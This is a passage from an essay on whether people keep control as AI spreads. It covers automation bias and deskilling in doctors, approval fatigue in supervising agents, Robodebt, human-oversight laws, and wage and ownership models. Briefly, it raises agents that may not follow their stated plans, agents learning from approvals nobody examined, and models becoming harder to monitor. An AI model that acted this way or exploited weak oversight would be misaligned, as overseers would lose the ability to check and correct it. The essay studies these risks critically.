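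The reversal fits the absorption view well, because poor automation caused a visible problem and the bank corrected it within weeks. It was also about as easy as a reversal can be, because the employees still knew the work and had a union to argue for them. If the bank had discovered its mistake three years later, it would have had to recruit and train new staff, and the union would have had no members left in those jobs to complain.

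## Whether human supervisors keep real authority

Commonwealth Bank could undo its mistake because its employees still knew the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in that position, because they predict supervising AI will become a large part of human work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that factories have already gone through such a change. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution involved manual labour, but factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots, respond to breakdowns and do by hand what the machines still can't. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Karen Levy's account of how truck drivers inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, secure loads and deal with paperwork. Much of that work would remain after software took over the motorway driving.

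This prediction is relevant to the claim that people can control individual AI deployments, but it could come true even if people have little control. For example, an official might spend all day supervising the benefits agent and never change one of its decisions.

### Supervision as a job

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies that were trying out generative AI, mostly in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance. The researchers interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. They saw workers move from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service representatives, for instance, now monitor a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves. The researchers did not find significant layoffs linked to AI.

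Part of this is a projection, because several of the tools were only ideas when the research began. Armstrong and Shah write that the new jobs would involve more supervision if the companies' projects succeeded. They mostly studied large, established firms, and note that the bigger change may come from new competitors that organise work in a completely different way.

Supervisory jobs also vary widely. Operators in nuclear power stations have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill those jobs. Armstrong and Shah expect a similar range with AI, from tedious checking of generated text to skilled troubleshooting. Unlike a beginner, an experienced doctor knows what good consultation notes look like, so she can quickly check an AI's. They therefore suggest training more experts in fields where AI is most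 useful, even though demand for beginners may fall in the short term. Firms that are hiring fewer beginners have little reason to pay for that training.

The study is decent evidence that people are moving into supervisory work, but it did not test whether they catch mistakes. To catch and correct mistakes, supervisors need enough knowledge to recognise them, time to look for them, information that doesn't come from the AI, and the power to overrule it.

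### Knowing enough to disagree

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

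| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment took place outside normal practice and used a fictitious AI product, so we can't infer from these percentages how often radiologists make such mistakes in hospitals.

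Teaching people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because only half their cases were affected, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the 11.6-point average gap.

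Supervisors can also lose knowledge they once had. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it matters most. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths during the examination, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

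Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. Only 19 doctors took part, and the study didn't report how long they spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

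A larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used AI, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, they did no better or worse afterwards than before. Some of them did very few examinations after giving up AI, and one did only 14.

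The Norwegian result deserves more weight, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and had more than three times as many examinations. But in both countries the doctors kept doing colonoscopies themselves. An assessor at the benefits office stops practising once the agent decides alone, and neither study measures what happens to skills in that case. Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting while the AI works. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without.

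### Time and effort

The more decisions an official has to review in a day, the less carefully they can review each one. An official who approves 40 decisions in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. With 400 decisions, the official has only 72 seconds for each.

People also correct AI less often when doing so takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if it took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI. A benefits office could easily create this problem by accident with a form that lets officials approve a refusal in one click but asks for a written justification if they overturn it.

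Time pressure may make experts' estimates less accurate without making them more likely to adopt an AI's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. A judgement counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake of their own in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgements about as often, but their estimates were further from the truth.

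People who approve one agent action after another start to pay less attention, as Anthropic's testers did. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". They also report that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The finding that Claude Code users judge plans much more carefully than permission requests is encouraging, but reading a plan closely helps only if the agent follows it.

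If developers train new systems on these approvals, an agent might learn that people are happy with actions they never really looked at.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep their skills up. Armstrong and Shah suggest borrowing from airport security, where random extra checks help screeners stay alert. The benefits office could similarly slip files with known errors into each official's queue. That would also show how many errors officials miss, which the office can't learn from the number of approvals.

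### Something to check the answer against

Supervisors can't do much with extra time if all their information comes from the system they are supervising. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources for its answers. They gave each of 46 doctors 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

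CORA helped overall, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one seemed to support it, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These are small numbers, and the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the doctors had written down their own answers first, a common remedy for automation bias, and some gave up correct answers anyway.

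A source the AI chose is a poor check on the AI, even when the source is genuine. If the benefits agent attaches a bank statement to its recommendation, the official can confirm that two deposits arrived in March, but can't tell from it that they were a loan. The AI's explanations are also a poor check. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate, and that showing the doctors a visual explanation did not remove the effect.

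Doctors may judge more independently at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot assisted with some real consultations. The researchers compared the doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot and could hardly tell them apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But we can infer little from this about how they would respond to a convincing wrong answer.

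Independent information may also become harder to get. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Laws that require a human reviewer

Many governments have responded to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions. Others stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

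Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. Worse, the policies can make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm, because a human signature reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting it. That seems right to me for benefit claims, where testing whether reviewers catch planted errors would be a small burden compared with the harm from wrong decisions.

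The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess claims for public benefits as high-risk and requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system, and they must stay alert to automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2027 for these systems. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what supervisors must be able to do but give little attention to whether anyone can realistically do it.

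### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. Its central calculation divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, and the scheme did not involve AI in today's sense.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December and then lost her job. From January she correctly reported no income and received benefits. Averaging assigned her A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden that amount each fortnight for six months.

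Officials had long used mismatches like this as a reason to investigate, and they could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department instead wrote to the woman and asked her to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be years old, the department used the average to calculate a debt. Before the scheme, it had handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At the scheme's height, it started about that many in a week.

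In theory, people could object effectively by asking the department to review a debt and then appealing to a tribunal. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted the ruling in that case without appealing, but kept using averages for everyone else. Few other people heard of the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. The national ombudsman also investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not settle whether the scheme was legal, although government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that it probably wasn't.

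Lawsuits from outside the government finally made it change the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid took individual recipients' cases to the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. Days later it conceded in court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid. The concession came 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million, and it later settled a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

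Having an official review every debt notice would not have been enough, because an official who applied the same rule would have reached the same wrong answer. Carney had the knowledge, the time and the payslips, but he could only overrule one debt at a time. The department also had little incentive to look for mistakes, since every wrongful debt that someone paid counted as a saving.

The way the scheme ended supports the absorption view. Courts, publicly funded lawyers and journalists stopped it, and the government had to pay people back. Defenders of the erosion view would point out that this took more than four years, even though anyone could check the calculation by hand. A claimant would find it much harder to show a court what was wrong with an AI agent's judgement of her whole file.

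### People with AI, and AI alone

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper reason for thinking people can supervise AI is that they doubt it will become meaningfully more capable than people who use it. They accept that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, but they think few important tasks are like chess.

Studies in medicine cast some doubt on this view. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model while they worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.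 In a later trial on how to treat patients, which *AI Consilium* also discusses, doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it but took longer, and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

In the CORA experiment, the doctors' first answers were right in 521 of 736 decisions. CORA was wrong in 48 of those 521 but right in 171 of the 215 that the doctors first got wrong, so it was right in 644 decisions overall (473 + 171). Doctors who kept all their correct answers and accepted every useful correction from CORA would have been right in 692 (521 + 171).

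| Who decides | Correct decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Doctors who always knew when to trust CORA | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors would have done better by accepting every answer CORA gave. But they also knew things that CORA didn't, and if they had judged perfectly when to trust it, they would have beaten it by 6.5 percentage points. Doctors may contribute more in a clinic, because exam questions leave out much of what they learn by examining and talking to a patient. However, CORA ran on a fairly weak model in this experiment, and a better one would leave fewer mistakes for doctors to catch.

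### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that people can check. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. (They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.)

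At the time, the evidence supported them. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Period | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
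| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A month earlier, de Neufville had written in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters were now nearly as good as the best human forecasters, after arguing the opposite in 2025. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the Metaculus scores also support the newer assessment.

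The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote specifically about teams, and no bot team has yet beaten the professionals. If chance sets the limit, the bots should stop improving at about their current level. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, also raises the question of whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass. Clear, repeated wins by the bots over the next few seasons would be strong evidence against the prediction.

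An organisation may replace people with AI even if the AI is no better than they are. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of top human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A ministry that can get equally good forecasts from software in an afternoon has a strong reason to use it, but it will then have fewer people who can tell when a forecast looks wrong.

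Alexander adds that it is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which ask what would happen if somebody did something. Supervisors depend on the answers. Before a minister withdraws the benefits agent, she will want to know how long claimants would wait without it. If she can ask only the agent's supplier, she is in much the same position as the doctors who had only CORA's sources.

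## Wages, ownership and demand when AI does the work

An official who supervises the benefits agent earns a salary even if she never corrects the agent. On the erosion view, that salary matters at least as much as her supervision. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people largely because they earn money in it and choose how to spend it. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. The two views conflict directly here, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy to keep needing human labour.

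### Earning and spending

About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe an economy in which people mostly produce things for other people.

Pensioners and shareholders also spend, so consumer demand does not depend on wages alone. Nor has labour's share stayed fixed at 60%. By the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers most businesses outside farming, it fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before generative AI. It would therefore be hard to attribute a further fall to AI with any confidence.

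Workers can also exert influence deliberately, for example by striking or by refusing to work in an industry they consider harmful. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such an industry could replace them with competent AI. They add that employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI labour has few equivalent costs. An employer might therefore choose the AI even where a person would do the job equally well for a wage that matched the AI's price.

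Wages could collapse even though companies need customers. A carmaker that replaces 1,000 workers saves all of their wages and loses only the sales of the few cars they would have bought from it. Every carmaker has the same incentive. Total demand need not collapse either, since the owners of the machines can spend the money themselves or invest it in more machines. The economy would then produce what the owners order, which might be data centres instead of bread.

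### Why wages could rise before they fall

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a graph in which wages grow for years and then collapse, shortly before AI takes over the last human task. They based it on simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In this model, production requires many tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do the rest.

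A much simpler example with invented numbers shows why wages might follow such a path. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 900 machines. Each unit of output takes one day of work, spread evenly over many tasks. A machine works as fast as a person but can do only the automated tasks. In a competitive market, the daily wage is roughly what one more worker would add to output.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Units produced per day | Units that one more worker would add |
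|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 80% | 500 | 5 |
| Just under 90% | Almost 1,000 | Almost 10 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 1 |

When machines can do half the tasks, each unit needs only half a day of human work, so 100 workers can make 200 units a day. Most of the machines stand idle because there aren't enough people to do the other half of the tasks, and one more worker would add two units a day. Workers become more valuable as they have fewer tasks left to do.

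Once automation passes 90%, all the machines are busy and there are more than enough people for the human tasks. One more worker can only join the machines on work that they also do, and so adds one unit, the same as another machine would. Wages have fallen by nine tenths from their peak, although output has never been higher and machines still can't do everything. (With more realistic assumptions, the fall would be less sudden, and the owners of machines would earn something before it.)

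Building more machines postpones the fall in wages. With 9,900 machines instead of 900, wages would keep rising until automation reached 99%. Summarizing the model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes a race between automation, which tends to lower wages, and investment in capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which raises them.

Whether wages rise or collapse depends mainly on how complex human tasks can get. If there is an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages rise forever when enough of the work is very complex, but eventually collapse when too little of it is. In one simulation where wages keep rising, both wages and output grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century.

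The model cannot show which of these worlds is the real one. In their main scenario for artificial general intelligence, Korinek and Suh assume that machines will be able to do everything within 20 years, to match the upper end of a forecast by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Narayanan and Kapoor effectively assume a long supply of complex tasks when they predict that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. That supply is probably not endless, since human brains have limits, but wages could still rise throughout the lifetime of everyone now working.

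Rising wages are hard to interpret because the absorption view predicts them, but Korinek and Suh's model also predicts them in the years before a collapse.

### Work that nobody bothers to automate

People might keep working even if AI could do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, and divides it into bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more useful elsewhere. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, Restrepo suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated".

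This only partly supports the absorption view. People keep their jobs in Restrepo's model, but growth no longer depends on those jobs, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. A strike by people in supplementary work might inconvenience their customers, but it would not bring a country to a halt. For workers to keep the power to do that, some bottleneck tasks must still require people, as they do when Korinek and Suh assume an endless supply of sufficiently complex tasks.

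Restrepo's result also depends on computing power being abundant, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note in *Discussion*, while praising the model's clear economic definition of AGI. If computing power stays scarce, workers can do much better.

### Comparative advantage at 50 cents an hour

The theory of comparative advantage gives economists an old reason to expect that people will always have work. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the version for AI, in which a superintelligence might trade with people even if they were like ants compared with it. An hour that the AI spends on one task can't go to another, so it may be worth leaving some tasks to people.

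Suppose that in one hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters, while a clerk can draft one contract or answer ten letters. The AI is better at both. But if the clerk spends an hour answering ten letters, she frees 15 minutes of the AI's time, enough to draft five contracts. She could have drafted only one herself in that hour, so both sides can gain if she answers letters.

Her pay depends on what a quarter of an hour of the AI's time is worth. If only one such system exists and a contract sells for $100, its owner gains $500 from the five extra contracts it writes in that time and could pay her almost that much. If instead anyone can run another copy for $2 an hour, a quarter of an hour costs 50 cents, and no employer will pay her more than that for an hour of letters. Switching to contracts won't help her, because competition will push their price down to about ten cents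 each.

The ceiling on her hourly wage is therefore the cost of running the AI for an hour, multiplied by the number of hours it needs to do an hour of her work:

- when anyone can copy the AI cheaply, $2 × 0.25 = $0.50
- when a shortage of chips or electricity raises the cost to $80 an hour, $80 × 0.25 = $20

Restrepo reaches the same conclusion for the whole economy, arguing that in the long run wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce people's work. Comparative advantage thus keeps people in work without guaranteeing them a decent wage. A minimum wage above the ceiling wouldn't help the clerk either, because her employer would replace her with the AI.

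A shortage of computing power could keep AI expensive enough for human wages to stay high for a long time. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and demand from other uses of AI, such as medical research, may raise the price of computing power. Wages for physical work are better protected, because a plumbing robot can't be copied like a program. But this protection weakens as companies build more chips, power stations and robots, and high wages give them a reason to build faster.

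A wage of 50 cents an hour would be less terrible than it sounds if AI also made most things very cheap. People could also, in principle, ignore the AI economy and go on working for one another, which should keep their living standards from falling below today's. But both arguments fail if people can't afford the land, energy and raw materials they need, which AI companies would also be bidding for. Farmers, for example, could not feed one another if a data centre had bought their fields. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could happen in an economy that looks very rich.

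The ceiling on wages disappears when customers want a human being. Some people will pay for a human nurse, priest or violinist even if a machine would do the job better, and for them more computing power is no substitute. The law can have the same effect, for instance if it requires judges to be human. This is one of the better arguments against a total collapse of wages, but such demand would have to be enormous to replace today's wages. If consumer spending stayed at 70% of GDP and households spent a fifth of that on services they insisted a person provide, those services would bring in 14% of GDP. To bring in 60%, they would have to make up six sevenths of all consumer spending.

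### Richer, with a smaller say

Workers can lose influence even if wages never collapse. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60% of them. Output then grows tenfold, while the workers' share falls to 10%. Their income rises by two thirds, from 60 units to 100, but the share of output they command is a sixth of what it was.

In ordinary shops, the workers would mostly notice that they were richer, but their smaller share would matter when they competed for things in fixed supply. If the price of building land rose tenfold along with output, their 100 units would buy only as much land as ten units did before, a sixth of what they used to buy. They would also have less influence over what the economy produces. A company that ignored workers as customers used to give up a large part of the market, but after the change it could do very well by selling only to the people and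 companies that received the other 900 units.

Those who expect institutions to absorb AI can fairly reply that buying power has never given people equal influence. A cleaner has much less of it than a surgeon, and neither decides how many data centres to build. Countries also rely on elections to protect people who have little money. But even on this argument, people would have to rely more on elections as their wages gave them less influence.

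### What the aristocracy's decline suggests about shareholders

People who no longer earned much could still live well if they owned the machines. Under this plan, people would be shareholders and collect the profits of an economy that AI runs.

Most people own very little. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of shares. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* cites an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that AI could make such differences in wealth permanent. If AI does all the work, including founding companies, nobody can get rich by working. If everyone also has an equally good AI adviser, everyone's investments grow at the same rate, and people who start with nothing still have nothing.

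Millidge argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that even the rich would lose their position. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landed aristocracy owned most of the capital and controlled politics in almost every society. Industry needed huge investments in mines, canals and factories, so the aristocrats should have been well placed to own it. But within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without a revolution.

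Millidge blames several features of rapid growth. New kinds of capital, such as factories, earned far more than land, and people who started with one small mill could become richer than a duke. Investors could not buy a share of all the growth, because most of it came from firms that were new or did not yet exist. An ordinary index fund still has this problem, because it holds large established companies and few start-ups. Landowners also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory on it would earn, so they could not charge the industrialist the full value of the site.

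Small losses of this kind add up. If newcomers take 1% of the economy from existing owners in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. If newcomers take 20%, it halves after just over three. Millidge thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates in practice.

Ownership also gives shareholders less control than it seems to. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and Millidge expects this gap to widen when AI systems run companies faster than investors can follow. People might own most of the economy on paper long after they stop directing it. Millidge still expects most people to live better than they do today, and thinks their political power would outlast their economic power.

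One reader of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average leaves out the many families who lost their titles and estates. A stronger objection is that factory managers and workers had interests of their own, whereas a well-aligned AI would serve its owner. On that view, the right comparison is an Industrial Revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. If AI companies solve alignment, human owners might keep their share of the wealth.

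Millidge's comparison also depends on who the newcomers are. The people who overtook the aristocrats could own mills and sue anyone who took them, whereas AI systems cannot legally own anything today. Unless the law changes, or AI systems gain control of companies that people own only in name, the newcomers who dilute existing fortunes will be other people. That could leave very few people holding power, but it would not by itself transfer power from people to machines. Ownership law is a clear means of human control, and people can defend it before any wages fall.

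### Public funds, cash and guaranteed jobs

Governments could spread ownership or income more widely. In the economy that produces 1,000 units, workers receive 100 and the owners of capital receive 900. A public fund that owned a third of all capital could pay workers 300 units, raising their share of output from 10% to 40%. Restoring their original 60% would take 500 units, or about 56% of capital income. No rich country redistributes on that scale now, but the owners would still keep 400 units, ten times what they had before AI.

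A public fund and a cash payment might give people the same income but different amounts of influence. A citizen who receives a monthly payment can choose what to buy with it. If she owns shares, she can also sell them or vote at the company's meeting, though her vote will have very little effect. A public fund with a third of the shares could strongly influence how companies behave, but the fund's managers would cast the votes, and she could influence them only through the government that appoints them.

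Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend to help close a budget gap, and a year later the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut. Although the fund belonged to the public, individual residents had no right to a fixed share of its earnings, but they could still vote against the politicians responsible for the cut.

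Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people in work. He wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care and education (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). When employers compete for workers, people can turn down a bad offer and demand better conditions, which a cash payment alone doesn't let them do.

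This proposal addresses influence more directly than a basic income, but only if other people need the work. Families would quickly miss carers who went on strike, whereas a strike by people whose jobs existed mainly to keep them occupied would save the government money. Slowing automation is another option. In Korinek and Suh's model, this could bring workers significant gains in a scenario that leads to AGI, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

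### Jobs and pay so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young workers in less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

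The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, mainly because employers have hired fewer young people. It is largest in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks, while employment has held steady or grown in occupations where AI mostly helps workers. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and part of it emerged before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

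Government economists have found similar signs. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they were not losing or leaving jobs at a faster rate. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

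The largest estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes retraining. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Irwin and Brown, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, but the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

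The 1.5 million figure is a weak measure of AI's effect. It is the difference between about 31.9 million actual jobs and the 33.4 million that would exist if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend, and nobody knows whether it would have. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. AI companies also have a stake in RAISE US. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

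Other researchers have looked for an effect and found little. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations had stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A year later, in October 2026, a new Budget Lab analysis still showed no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

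In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use at work might first be common enough to visibly affect graduates. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

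These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu's main comparisons cover all recent graduates, while the Census Bureau paper focuses on the most exposed majors, so a loss in a few fields could fail to show up in the average for all graduates. Unemployment figures also leave out some of the damage, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, even though she earns less than she expected and learns little about programming.

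The evidence on pay is less consistent. In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed and less exposed occupations differed in employment rather than in base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations where people used AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest earners lost most, while top earners showed no significant effect. The two studies use different data and measures of exposure, and neither result is strong enough to justify dismissing the other.

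So far, the evidence favours the absorption view's forecast for the economy as a whole, but there are warning signs for young office workers. The evidence is a much weaker guide to the long run, because Korinek and Suh's model does not predict a general fall in wages until machines can do most tasks.

How jobs disappear does matter for control, however. The 45 employees at Commonwealth Bank had a union to fight for their jobs. When a company leaves 45 vacancies unfilled, it has no one to notify, and the graduates who would have applied don't know they were affected and have never met one another.

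## Whether states stay answerable when they need citizens less

Graduates who can't find work can still vote, so a government that wants to win the next election has to care about them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would be enough. They argue that even democracies serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for money, soldiers, police, and officials who apply the law. If AI supplied all of this, elections might continue but matter less.

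### What citizens supply

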